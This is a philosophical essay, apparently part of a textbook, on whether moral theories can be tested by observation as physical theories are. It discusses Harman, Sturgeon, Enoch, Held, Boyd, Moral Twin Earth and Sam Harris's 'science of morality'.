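We could try the same approach in ethics. Suppose there are two properties, being what we ought-1 to do and being what we ought-2 to do. Ross's principles are true of ought-1, and the principle of producing the best consequences is true of ought-2. Then Ross and Moore were both right, each about his own property. But suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001. You know that you ought-1 to keep it and ought-2 to break it. A geometer can study both Euclid's geometry and another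 one, but you can't both keep the promise and break it, so you still have to decide what to do.

Clarke-Doane presents this as a new version of Moore's open question argument, meant to show that no fact, natural or not, settles what to do. Even a fact about what we ought to do would not settle it, since we could always ask why we should be guided by that "ought" and not another.

An intuitionist could answer that only one of these properties has real authority over us, and that intuition tells us which. But people who use ought-2 can say the same about their property. The intuitionist could instead attack pluralism about mathematics, which is far from established. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Of the 478 philosophers who answered a question about it in the 2020 survey, 38 per cent thought it is definitely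 true or definitely false, whether or not we can find out which, and 29 per cent thought it is neither. Pluralists also seem to need a single answer to whether a given set of axioms is consistent. If mathematics has one true set of axioms, mathematicians have to explain how they could have found it by reflection, which is much the same problem as Ross's.

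## Do moral observations test moral theories as observations test physics?

When two physicists disagree about a basic principle, one of them can often suggest an experiment, whereas Ross could only ask Moore's followers to reflect again. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought this difference was the basic problem with ethics. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Harman (1977) asks whether we can test moral principles out in the world, as physicists test theirs.

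According to one moral principle, if either five people or one person must die, you should always save the five. If six accident victims reach a hospital and the doctor can save either the worst injured or the other five, it seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. But if five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man who came in for routine tests is a match for all of them, the principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs. Surely the doctor must not, so the principle fails.

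When we test a moral principle against imagined cases, we only compare it with our feelings about those cases, although the procedure resembles a scientific test. Physicists do thought experiments too, relying on a sense of what would happen that comes from long familiarity with current theory, but they can also run experiments in the laboratory.

### The cat and the proton

Suppose you come round a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. Harman says you don't need to work out that this is wrong, because you can see that it is. He counts this as an observation even though it depends on moral views you already hold, because he thinks every observation depends on theory. Even to see that children are burning a cat, you have to know what children, cats and petrol are. Someone without that knowledge would see something different, even if the same pattern of light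 reached their eyes.

If an observation is any opinion we form as a direct result of perceiving something, there are moral observations. They can conflict with our principles, and we then have to choose, as scientists do, between changing the principle and deciding that we were biased or made a mistake.

Harman thinks ethics and physics differ in what explains the observations. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and on seeing a trail immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman's argument goes roughly as follows:

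1. Someone's making an observation is evidence for a theory only if the best explanation of why they made it includes something the theory describes.
2. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye.
3. The best explanation of your thought that the children are doing wrong includes the burning cat and your moral upbringing. It does not also need the fact that burning the cat is wrong.
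4. So the physicist's observation is evidence for a physical theory, but yours is not evidence for a moral theory.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "observation", which Harman himself points out. Your observation can be *what* you think, that the act is wrong, or the event of your thinking it. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. A principle against causing needless suffering may well explain why the act is wrong, but neither the principle nor the wrongness seems to explain why the thought occurred to you.

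Harman argues that even if the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong, their belief that it is wrong, rather than the wrongness itself, explains what they do, and so what you see. They would have done the same if the belief had been false.

Line 1 is the most disputable part of the argument and needs careful wording. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, points out that I can know that a pan of water on the stove will boil, even though the future boiling doesn't help explain my belief. So we can't require every fact to explain our belief in it. Schechter's improved version is roughly that we lose any justification for believing in a kind of property if we have good reason to think that such properties play no part in the best explanation of our total evidence. He exempts properties whose existence our evidence already entails.

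An intuitionist could use this exception. If our evidence includes the fact that burning the cat is wrong, we can accept moral facts even if they explain nothing else. But the intuitionist then has to know that fact in some way other than Harman's, and cannot use his comparison with physics to support it.

### Numbers, watches and the average American

Harman considers whether we confirm "you ought to keep your promises" the way we confirm that five and seven are twelve, since we can't see numbers either. He rejects the comparison because physicists use mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations are indirect evidence for mathematics. He thinks we never seem to need a purely moral assumption to explain why someone observed something. Clarke-Doane, in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood this contrast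 because they confuse justifying our moral beliefs with explaining why those beliefs are reliable.

Harman did not conclude that no action is wrong. Facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, but they are still facts, because we can define them in terms of facts about actual Americans. Similarly, the fact that your watch is good may not explain anything you observe, but the fact that it keeps accurate time explains why it agrees with the time on the radio, and its goodness may consist in facts like that. If wrongness also consisted in facts that explain what we observe, we could have observational evidence about right and wrong.

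It is hard to say which facts those are. A watch's function largely determines what makes it good, but in the doctor's case the interests of the man in Room 306 conflict with those of the five patients. Harman thought that any definition of what the doctor ought to do that took all these interests into account would be complex and vague.

That might not matter, because nobody can say exactly how colours reduce to physics either. But we still find it useful to say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thought we never have a similar reason to mention actual wrongness when we explain people's moral observations, since it is always more accurate to mention their moral views. He was not a moral sceptic, however. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline 2015) explains that Harman answered his own challenge with a relativist theory that reduces moral properties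 to natural ones.

### Hitler's depravity and Woodworth's conveniences

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we mention moral facts in explanations all the time. Sturgeon was one of the *Cornell realists*, who hold that moral properties are natural properties but we can't define them in other terms. Richard Boyd is usually counted as another. One of Sturgeon's examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group of travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada mountains. Woodworth saw to his own comfort instead of organising the search because, in Sturgeon's words, he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also thinks that slavery in North America was worse than earlier slavery in Latin America, and that this helps explain why widespread moral opposition to slavery arose when and where it did.

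To decide whether such explanations are genuine, Sturgeon uses a counterfactual test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. If a supposed fact is completely irrelevant to why something happened, then the thing would have happened even if the supposed fact had not been a fact. Applied to Hitler, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Moral properties supervene on natural ones, so Hitler could not have failed to be morally depraved unless his character had been different in other ways.
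2. If he had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led to his orders.
3. So if he had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews.
4. So his depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered it.

The cat example passes the test in the same way. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and you would not have thought that they were acting wrongly. Sturgeon notes that this is an empirical claim about you. A man who hates children and thinks that any child having fun must be doing something wrong would have condemned them anyway, so the wrongness does not help to explain *his* judgement.

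Harman might instead have been asking whether you would still think the children's act was wrong if they burned the cat exactly as before but it wasn't wrong. Surely you would. Sturgeon agrees, but he says the same is true of the physicist. If physics were so badly mistaken that vapour trails did not indicate protons, the physicist would still have thought, "There goes a proton." Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights for the Cornell Realist Variety*, gives the real example of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought they had detected. So both observations pass the test if we assume that our background theories are roughly right, and both fail if we assume that they are badly wrong.

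This is a good reply to someone who takes physics for granted but not ethics. It is less helpful if we want to test one moral theory against another. Suppose your neighbour thinks that the suffering of animals does not matter. He can agree with you about what the children did, how you were brought up and how horrified you were, and he would have predicted your reaction as confidently as you would. Let E be the fact that you judged the act wrong, and K all these facts about the act and about you:

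Pr(E | your theory and K) = Pr(E | your neighbour's theory and K)

Evidence that is equally probable on two theories does not favour either. A physicist who denied that protons exist would be in a worse position, since he would have to explain the trail and why such trails bend as they do in a magnetic field. Sturgeon could say that K is not neutral, because the moral facts helped to shape your upbringing, but he would then have to explain how they did so.

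### Could wrongness cause anything?

Harman asked for such an account in a 1986 reply. He thought Sturgeon's test could not establish a genuine explanation unless we had some idea of how an act's wrongness could cause anyone to disapprove of it. We can't just make up a story in which wrongness changes the light that reaches the observer's eyes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin jokingly used the name "morons" for the particles such a story would need.

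Harman points out that two things can vary together when neither affects the other. If the shadow of a falling tree had not crossed the lane, the tree would not have blocked the lane, but the shadow didn't block anything. A *moral epiphenomenalist* thinks wrongness likewise has no effects of its own, though it depends on an act's natural features. The epiphenomenalist can accept all of Sturgeon's counterfactuals.

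Sturgeon answered that this argument would also apply to genes and pains. They depend on the behaviour of particles much as wrongness depends on natural facts, yet hardly anyone concludes that they have no effects. So he thought we need some special reason to be epiphenomenalists about morality. Field reports the philosopher Alex Miller's objection that if epiphenomenalism is even possible, passing Sturgeon's test isn't enough to make a property relevant, as Sturgeon had claimed it was.

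Field considers whether a theory by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit could help. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass container and the glass cracks. A particular molecule, or group of molecules, breaks the glass, but we still say it cracked because the water was boiling, since boiling made sure that some molecule or other would hit the glass hard enough. Wrongness may work the same way. If the children had drowned the cat instead of burning it, you would still have condemned them, so your reaction did not depend on the details. Field defends Miller's view that this does not rescue moral facts, because someone who knew all the underlying natural facts would already know how you would have reacted in similar cases and would learn nothing more from being told that the act was wrong.

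A simpler problem is that cruelty explains your reaction better than wrongness does. Burning and drowning are both cruel, whereas forging a cheque is wrong but not cruel, and it would not have horrified you. Similarly, Schechter suggests that slavery's critics responded to the suffering it caused. If so, slavery's badness adds nothing to the explanation of their response.

Sturgeon would reply that these are not rival explanations, because Woodworth's badness consisted in his vanity and his indifference to the people he was supposed to help, much as water is H2O. Sturgeon regards this as a discovery, not a definition. But Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) points out that he then has to explain how people make such discoveries. Chemists can split water into hydrogen and oxygen, but it isn't clear what experiment would show what Woodworth's badness consisted in.

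One could also say that "cruel" is a moral word. Many of the most convincing moral explanations use words like this, which philosophers call *thick* because they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Few people would deny that kindness encourages friendship, or that racial oppression caused protests in apartheid South Africa. Cline argues that these examples may not help the Cornell realists. He adopts, without fully defending, Väyrynen's theory that the evaluation is not part of what such words mean, and that listeners supply it because they share the speaker's attitudes. If this is right, an explanation that mentions cruelty or oppression is a description, and the only clearly moral explanations are those that mention goodness or wrongness itself, which are much less convincing.

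Not everyone who believes in moral facts can use Sturgeon's reply. Moore and Ross thought that moral properties were not natural properties, and present-day realists who agree with them usually deny that moral facts cause anything.

### Do moral facts need to explain anything?

Such a realist can attack line 1 of Harman's argument instead. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute one such attack to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. If Smith lies in the sun all day, that is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, even though lying in the sun explains the sunburn and not the other way around. Similarly, the children's cruelty could be evidence that they are acting wrongly, because the cruelty *makes* the act wrong. The wrongness would not need to explain anything.

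McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, goes further, arguing that observations can confirm moral claims as they confirm scientific ones if we stop assuming that an observation confirms a claim only when the claim explains it. On her view, we can accept this even if we also think that moral facts are necessary, have no effects and can be known a priori. Mathematics makes this combination more plausible, because experience can bear on what mathematicians know a priori even though numbers have no effects.

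Thomson's example shows that line 1 is too strong as Harman states it. But we know that sunbathing leads to sunburn because people have seen a lot of sunburn. To treat cruelty as evidence of wrongness, we need a similar link between the two, and nobody found that link by observing cruelty and then checking separately for wrongness. So observation can support the verdict about these children, given the principle that cruelty is wrong. It is harder to see how observation supports the principle itself, which is what Harman asked about.

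David Enoch, a defender of non-natural moral facts, accepts that we should not believe in things that do no work for us, but denies that the work has to be explanatory. According to Schechter, who has written with Enoch on this subject, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We are justified in believing in protons because we can't do without them when we try to explain the world.
2. Deciding what to do is a project with the same standing as explaining the world.
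3. So we are also justified in believing whatever we can't do without when we try to decide what to do.
4. When you deliberate about a hard choice, you have to assume that there is an answer to the question of what you should do.
5. So we are justified in believing that there are facts about what we should do.

Suppose you are wondering whether to break your promise and leave your friend's dog. If you thought nothing counted for or against leaving, you could still toss a coin, but it would make little sense to keep thinking about it.

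One might object to line 3 that needing a belief does not make it true. A climber who has to jump a crevasse may need to believe that she will reach the other side, whether or not she will. But a similar objection applies to line 1. Needing protons to explain our observations gives us a reason to believe in them only if the world has explanations of the kind we look for, and we have no independent proof that it does. Enoch can fairly ask why we trust this assumption and not the one behind line 3.

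Line 4 is easier to resist. A person choosing between two jobs may only be trying to find out which she would prefer after thinking it over. She needs there to be an answer, but it could be a fact about her that depends on what she wants. Enoch would say this misdescribes what it is like to deliberate, because she is trying to make the right choice, not to predict her preferences.

The conclusion is also about what we should do in general, including in matters of prudence, so Enoch needs a further argument to reach moral facts in particular. And his argument does not establish which moral principles are true. Ross and Moore could both deliberate well, each assuming there was an answer. So even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it defends belief in moral facts without giving us a way to test a moral theory.

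### Seeing that something is wrong

Harman granted that you can "see" that burning the cat is wrong, but he didn't mean that your eyesight alone justifies the belief. Some philosophers do hold a view like that, and if they are right, Ewing was wrong to think that only intuition could provide a starting point.

Chudnoff describes one way to defend the view by combining two claims. The first is that we can see more than shapes and colours. We can see that something is a pine tree or that one ball knocked another away, so perhaps we can also see that an act is wrong. The second is Huemer's rule about seemings, limited to perception. Under this rule, if an act looks wrong to you, you have some justification for believing that it is.

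Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, argues for the first claim by the *method of contrast*, in which you compare two experiences of the same scene that differ overall and look for the best explanation of the difference. For example, a forest may look different to you once you have learnt to recognise pines. In the moral case, one person sees the burning cat as an outrage, while another, who lacks normal sympathy, sees only a burning cat. Perhaps the best explanation is that wrongness is part of what the first person perceives.

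The two people also feel differently, which might explain the contrast without any perception of wrongness. Werner answers that emotions may themselves be perceptions. Some philosophers deny this because we can blame people for what they feel but do not blame them for what they see, an argument Werner rejects.

Another objection is that moral experiences may depend on moral beliefs. If you are convinced that your neighbour is a thief, you may "see" him stealing when he wheels his own bicycle out of the shed, but this should not make you more confident that he is a thief. Similarly, if the cat's treatment looks wrong to you only because you already believe that cruelty is wrong, the experience does not support that belief. Werner defends moral perception against this objection too, and argues that we could perceive moral properties even if they had no causes or effects.

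Chudnoff is not convinced that seeing an act as wrong is enough to justify believing that it is wrong. When you see that a traffic light is red, you are aware of what makes your belief true. Suppose you also seemed to see that you should brake. That would be true partly because of the traffic laws, which you can't see. Whether the children are acting wrongly likewise depends on things you can't see, such as whether you have wandered onto a film set, and perhaps on which moral principles are correct.

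The film set is not much of a problem by itself, because a wax apple can also fool you, and nobody infers that people can't see apples. But you could expose the wax apple or the film set by looking from another angle, whereas you couldn't see a moral principle from any angle. Werner discussed these points in later work and concluded that we are more likely to perceive that there is something bad about an act than that it is wrong all things considered. This resembles Ross's view that we can be sure of a prima facie duty but not of the final verdict.

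McGrath has a more modest account of moral perception. On her view, as Chudnoff explains it, perception gives you new *non-moral* information, and you use it to update your moral beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose that before you turned the corner, you thought there was a 2 per cent chance that anyone there was doing something seriously wrong. You were also 99 per cent confident that if anyone there was burning a cat for fun, they were doing something seriously wrong. When you see the cat, your new confidence should be your old *conditional* confidence:

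Pr-new(they are doing wrong) = Pr-old(they are doing wrong, given that they are burning a cat for fun) = 0.99

This account fits the experience of seeing something terrible, because the change can be instant and you need not be aware of drawing any conclusion. But you had the figure of 99 per cent before you looked, and seeing the cat did nothing to justify it. Chudnoff argues that such accounts leave the main question open. If your background beliefs include moral ones, we still have to ask where those came from, and the answer might be reason. If they are all non-moral, you could presumably have inferred the verdict from them, which brings us back to Sparks and Smithies. Chudnoff notes that McGrath has resisted this reasoning.

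Emotions might do better than eyesight, since your horror is about how bad the act is. But the British philosopher Michael Brady points out that emotions often lead us to ask questions instead of settling them. Suppose you wake up the morning after a party feeling guilty about how you behaved. Even with no particular reason to distrust the feeling, you would not just conclude that you had behaved badly. You would try to remember what you had done, and whether it was anything to feel guilty about. When you see a red traffic light, you don't look for further reasons to think it is red.

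The example suggests that guilt alone does not justify a moral belief, though it may be a good reason to start asking questions. Brady's case may be special because you can't remember what the guilt is about, whereas when you feel horror at the cat's treatment, you can clearly see what the children are doing. But then what you see may support your belief, and the horror may only draw your attention to it.

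### Held's moral experience

Perception and emotion happen to us, but the American philosopher Virginia Held thinks that the real test of moral theories comes when we act. In *The Validity of Moral Theories* (1983), she agrees with Harman that we can't test them by *empirical* experience, which for her means observing what is the case. She proposes that we can test them by *moral* experience, the experience of choosing, acting, approving or disapproving of what others do, and living with the results.

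A scientific theory predicts what we will observe. Held says that a moral theory makes a "prediction" of a different sort, about what a particular person ought to do in particular circumstances. The test works roughly like this:

1. Start with a general principle, such as "do not torture human beings".
2. Add the facts of a situation you are in, for example that you are guarding a prisoner and someone has told you to torture him.
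3. Deduce the prediction, which is that you ought not to torture this man.
4. Choose what to do, and do it.
5. Judge whether you acted rightly. If you did what the theory told you not to do and you judge that this was right, you have evidence against the theory.

You can also carry out the test by approving or disapproving of what someone else does. Held suggests that a person who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may watch a punishment and find that he is less of a retributivist than he thought. Or someone who thinks that helping people matters less than not harming them may be unexpectedly dismayed to see people starve because others would not help.

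Held does not count every reaction. She excludes actions that result from weakness of will, and she lets us dismiss feelings we can trace to nausea, drink, popular opinion or a childhood association. She admits that it is often hard to tell which of our choices are genuine, but thinks we can do our best to be honest and will not always be wrong.

Held denies that Kant's universal law test is a test in this sense. Asking whether you could will your maxim as a law for everyone compares one part of your moral thinking with another, so it checks only whether your views are coherent. She says the same about thought experiments, which would include the case of Room 306. A scientific theory that was merely coherent would be a poor one, and Held thinks we should hold moral theories to the same standard. Her method is similar to reflective equilibrium, but it requires actual choices, not imagined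 ones. That is sometimes an advantage, since people are often wrong about how they would react. But we learn a good deal from thinking about Room 306, and it would be strange if our refusal counted as evidence only once a doctor was standing over the patient with a knife.

The obvious objection is that step 5 is circular. You can't judge that you acted rightly without some view about what is right. If that view is the theory you are testing, the theory will always pass, and if it comes from a rival theory, you have only learnt that the two theories disagree. Held gives two replies. The first is that scientists have the same difficulty, because all observation depends on theory to some extent, and an observation that conflicts with one theory may make sense only in the light of another. The second is that a theory can imply that you should shoot, but you still have to choose whether to do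 it, and the theory doesn't fully determine either what you choose or whether your choice is right.

Held is right that people's choices can surprise them and go against their theories. But a test must respond to what the theory is about, as well as being independent of the theory. A coin toss is independent of your moral theory, but it can't show whether torture is wrong. A thermometer can test a weather forecast because it is independent of the forecast and responds to the actual temperature. Held would have to show that our choices respond to what is right, and a guard who tortures a prisoner and feels sure afterwards that he did his duty is a reason to doubt that they do. She insists that a theory isn't valid just because people accept it, since anyone can dispute it on the basis of their own tests, but that would let the guard dispute her theory too.

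Held replies to the problem of disagreement partly by arguing that critics make an unfair comparison. They compare a simple observation, such as "the litmus paper has turned blue", with a complicated moral judgement, such as "this woman ought not to have an abortion". If we ask instead whether it is better for someone to be free of severe pain, other things equal, nearly everyone agrees. We also don't count everyone's opinion in science. Students in laboratory classes constantly get results that conflict with the laws of mechanics, and physicists ignore those results. Held adds that a person who tests moral theories may lose her job for offending someone, which scientists rarely have to fear.

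These are reasonable points, though the example of pain is less useful than it looks. We can use the colour of litmus paper to choose between two hypotheses about what is in a flask. Almost every moral theory implies that severe pain is bad, so we can't use that judgement to choose between Ross and Moore. People disagree about the judgements that would separate them, such as whether to break a promise for a very small gain.

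Held herself describes an important difference between the two kinds of test. She says that in perception we ought to be passive and let the world impose its truth on us, while in action we ought to impose our choices on the world. But an experiment can refute a theory only because the result does not depend on what the experimenter wants. Her most persuasive examples are passive ones. The retributivist did not choose to be appalled by the punishment, and we take his reaction seriously partly because he expected to approve. Harman could then ask, as he did about the cat, whether the man's upbringing and what he saw are enough to explain his reaction.

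## Can ethics be an empirical science?

Held wanted moral theories to face tests of their own, different from the tests that scientists use. Other writers think ordinary science can find out what is right. People use the phrase "science of morality" for at least three projects, however:

- finding out what people think is right, and why they think so. A psychologist might ask a thousand people whether you may leave your friend's dog to go on holiday, and check whether the answers depend on how appealing the dog is.
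- finding the means to an end that everyone accepts. If we agree that the dog should not suffer, a vet can tell us how long it can safely be alone.
- finding out which ends and principles are right in the first place.

Someone who thinks that reason alone settles the basic moral principles can still accept evidence from psychologists and vets. Only a science that could establish which ends we should pursue would contradict that view. Crisp's *Science and Morality* quotes Sidgwick's remark that explaining people's conduct is "essentially different" from determining which conduct is right. But Sidgwick also thought that we can learn the means to our ideals only by studying the facts.

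It is easy to mistake a science of how to achieve ends for a science of which ends are worth pursuing. If psychologists could measure pleasure, a hedonist could use their results to find out which acts are right, but this would leave open Sayre-McCord's question of how anyone knows that value is a matter of pleasure.

The American writer Richard Carrier argues that a science of means is all we need. Surgeons have learnt by observation that they ought to stitch up their patients, and this "ought" is true because surgeons want their patients to live. His argument runs roughly like this:

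1. It is true that a person ought to do something only if doing it best achieves what that person wants.
2. What a person morally ought to do is what they ought to do above all else.
3. So it is whatever best achieves what they would want most if they knew all the relevant facts.
4. Science can discover what people would want and how they can get it.
5. So science can discover what people morally ought to do.

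The problem is line 1, which Carrier defends by saying that nobody has found another way to make an "ought" true. Kant and Ross thought they had, and no experiment has shown that they were wrong. A handbook for poisoners could also be as well tested as one for surgeons. If a poisoner would still want his victim dead above all else after learning all the facts, the argument implies that he morally ought to use the dose his handbook recommends. Carrier could predict that no fully informed person would want this. He might be right, but it is odd to think that the wrongness of poisoning people depends on that prediction.

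### Goodness and water

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, the Cornell realist Richard Boyd (1988) makes a more careful proposal, which does not make morality depend on what each person wants. He argues that people could discover what goodness is much as chemists discovered what water is. Even before chemistry, people who talked about water were talking about H2O, because they drank it and washed in it, and their dealings with it shaped what they said. Boyd's general theory is that a word refers to a property, roughly, if causal processes tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

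Boyd compares goodness to health, which also has no molecular formula. Being healthy involves many things, such as sleeping well, fighting off infections and having a strong heart. These tend to occur together because each helps to sustain the others, or because something else sustains them all. Boyd calls this a *homeostatic property cluster*. Doctors have to investigate what belongs in the cluster, and some of their findings are surprising. Health also has borderline cases that no discovery could settle, as do biological species, because one species develops gradually out of another.

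Applied to morality, the theory goes like this:

1. Some things satisfy important human needs. They include food and medical care, and probably also love, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and control over one's own life.
2. In moderation, these goods support one another. Mutual respect, education, democracy and even rules of courtesy help to hold them together.
3. The word "good" refers to this cluster, including whatever holds it together.
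4. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes the cluster.

Boyd says the goods can conflict, but no more hopelessly than speed, comfort and economy do in car design. Good designers balance these qualities, and better engineering can improve all of them at once.

If this is right, the basic truths about goodness are a posteriori. Boyd says that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. He includes observation of oneself and the sympathetic understanding of other people, which psychologists and historians also rely on. Political history provides the experiments. Nobody could find out how much people need art until some societies had the leisure to produce it, and Boyd thinks people had to learn from the first democracies before they could see how peculiar slavery was. He also thought socialist societies were only beginning to provide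 data about equality. He wrote this a year before most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe fell, and anyone who accepts his method should presumably count their fall as data too.

Moral inquiry of this kind has to begin with beliefs that are at least roughly true. Boyd points out that seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything except that matter is made of small particles, and that this one belief was enough to get chemistry started. He thinks ethics had an easier start, because it is no accident that creatures like us can recognise many of our own needs. Even if most people were wrong to think that morality comes from God, they could still have learnt about it, just as biologists before Darwin learnt a great deal of anatomy while believing that God had designed every animal.

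Boyd does not claim to have proved any of this. He offers his view of goodness as a worked example and says he will not defend it against rival moral theories. He also sets aside obligation and justice, which is a large omission, because he thinks a consequentialist can derive them from goodness. We might learn from Boyd's science how much friendship and trust you would destroy by leaving the dog. But Ross thought a promise matters apart from any good that comes of keeping it, and Boyd assumes from the start that Ross was wrong.

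### Moral Twin Earth

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a different chemical, XYZ. It seems that the word "water" refers to XYZ when the people there use it. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", both are right. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar story against Boyd. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out their objection, which goes roughly as follows:

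1. On Earth, let us imagine, the property that causally regulates people's use of "good" is producing the most happiness.
2. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. But the property that regulates their use of it is passing Kant's universal law test.
3. So if Boyd is right, the word refers to different properties on the two planets.
4. Suppose an Earthling says it would be good to kill the man in Room 306 for his organs, and a Twin Earthling says it would not be good. If line 3 is true, they do not contradict each other.
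5. But they obviously do.
6. So Boyd's theory is wrong.

If the argument works, "good" doesn't get its meaning the way "water" does. Two communities' moral words would mean the same thing if both communities used them in the same way to decide what to do, even if different properties had shaped that use.

Väyrynen replies that this leaves out part of Boyd's theory. On this theory, a word refers to goodness only if its causal links to goodness help people get closer to the truth over time. We therefore have to ask whether the two communities would come to agree if they kept thinking about the matter, free from bias and bad luck. If they would, they were probably talking about the same property, and at least one of them had a poor theory of it, so line 3 is false. If they would never agree, at most one community is getting closer to the truth about goodness, and some further difference between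 them must explain why. Perhaps one of them started with much worse beliefs, uses a method that doesn't work for finding out about goodness, or doesn't really use the word in the same way. Väyrynen thinks line 5 is no longer obvious once we add such a difference to the story.

This is a good reply to the story as Horgan and Timmons tell it, but it does not remove the worry behind the story. If the Earthling and the Twin Earthling stood on either side of the man in Room 306, one with a scalpel and the other trying to take it away, they would disagree about what to do. We can see this without knowing what their descendants will think. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) suggests combining naturalism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last "ought" before we act. That explains the conflict, but it also means that no science could discover the "ought" that finally matters. Horgan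 and Timmons have continued to defend their argument. *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* answers Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to show that our intuitions about the case are unreliable.

One can also accept that the two communities refer to different things. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a related challenge by the philosopher Sharon Street, who argued that other communities' evaluative words could have referred to other properties, and that nothing independent of everybody's attitudes would make one community's "good" better than another's. Timothy Williamson answers in *Good as Usual* (2025) that if the communities do not disagree, both may be stating truths that are independent of anyone's mind. The *Comments* endorse this answer and note that Boyd had already said something similar. Only which property we use the word for depends on us, and this is true of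 every word.

Williamson's answer defends the claim that there are moral facts, but it is little help to anyone who hoped that a science of goodness would show us how to live. The doctor would still have to decide whether to operate, as with Clarke-Doane's two kinds of "ought".

### Tea with Plato and Aristotle

Boyd's theory requires that moral inquiry has, on the whole, got closer to the truth. In science, we can point to successes. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, imagines using a time machine to invite Plato and Aristotle to tea. We tell them about aeroplanes, computers and modern medicine, and they conclude that our physics and chemistry must have got something right. They can be impressed without knowing any modern physics because they already know that flying is hard. Then we tell them that slavery is illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread. Aristotle,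 who approved of slavery, is unmoved, and Plato, who deplored democracy, is appalled. Lenman concludes that we count these changes as progress only because we already hold the moral views they express. If slavery had spread instead, and people had come to like it, they would regard its spread as progress.

Evidence might do more to persuade Aristotle at the tea party than Lenman expects. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves. This is a factual claim, and we could show him the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became one of the great orators of the nineteenth century. Boyd is right that evidence of this kind has changed moral views. But suppose Aristotle accepted the evidence and still said that giving a few people the leisure to do philosophy justified enslaving others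 who were just as intelligent. Lenman's point would then apply, because we would disagree with Aristotle about which goods matter and for whom, and we would have no further observation to show him.

### Harris and the comparison with health

A better-known proposal comes from the American neuroscientist Sam Harris, whose book *The Moral Landscape* (2010) has the subtitle *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

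1. Morality and values depend on conscious minds, which can experience well-being and suffering.
2. Minds and their states are natural phenomena, and the laws of nature constrain them.
3. So moral questions have right and wrong answers, which science could in principle discover.

In the landscape of the title, peaks represent well-being and valleys represent misery. Harris allows that there may be several peaks, so different ways of life could be equally good, but he thinks there are many more ways to go wrong.

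Line 3 does not follow. Promises also depend on minds, since a world of rocks would not contain any, but that doesn't mean the only thing that matters about a promise is how people feel when somebody breaks it. Harris needs the stronger premise that well-being is all that ultimately matters. The philosopher Russell Blackford objected that this premise "does not come from science", and the physicist Sean Carroll made a similar complaint. Carroll (2011), in a blog post titled *The Moral Landscape* after Harris's book, accepts that people who misunderstand the world make moral mistakes, but denies that this makes morality a part of science.

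Harris replies that the same objection would rule out medicine as a science. No experiment shows that we should value health. Some people don't care about their health, and nobody can define the word precisely. For example, a doctor would be puzzled by an ordinary patient who complained that he could jump only 30 inches, but would take the complaint seriously from a basketball player who used to manage 40. Yet there are plainly facts about health, and medicine discovers them. Harris thinks a science of morality can take the value of well-being for granted in the same way.

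In 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best short refutation of his book, and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. More than 400 people entered. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014) presents the winning essay, by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy in Atlanta. Born attacks Harris's comparison of ethics with medicine. He argues that medicine has to assume health is good, because practising medicine means trying to promote health, but that Kant was still doing ethics when he denied that well-being was the highest good. Born also answers Harris's point that all science relies on values such as respect for evidence. Physicists use those values to choose between theories, and the values don't settle the choice in advance. Harris's premise, however, already implies that some form of consequentialism is true, which is the sort of question a science of morality was supposed to answer.

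The case of the man in Room 306 shows that the comparison with health establishes little. A doctor may know from medical science that operating will leave five people healthy and one dead, and that not operating will leave one healthy and five dead. Nobody would say that this makes the operation medically advisable. Harris could answer that if doctors did such things, people would be terrified of hospitals and well-being would fall, which is probably true. But many people think the killing would be wrong even if nobody ever found out, and they aren't disagreeing with Harris about how frightened people would be.

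In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* (2014), his reply to Born, Harris defines "science" as all our efforts to form justified beliefs about reality, so a plumber who tests a pipe for leaks is thinking like a scientist. He does not mind if readers accept that there are moral truths but prefer not to call the search for them science. He also says that every science rests on intuitions it cannot prove, since we can't use logic to justify logic. He thinks one of these intuitions is that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad and that we should avoid it.

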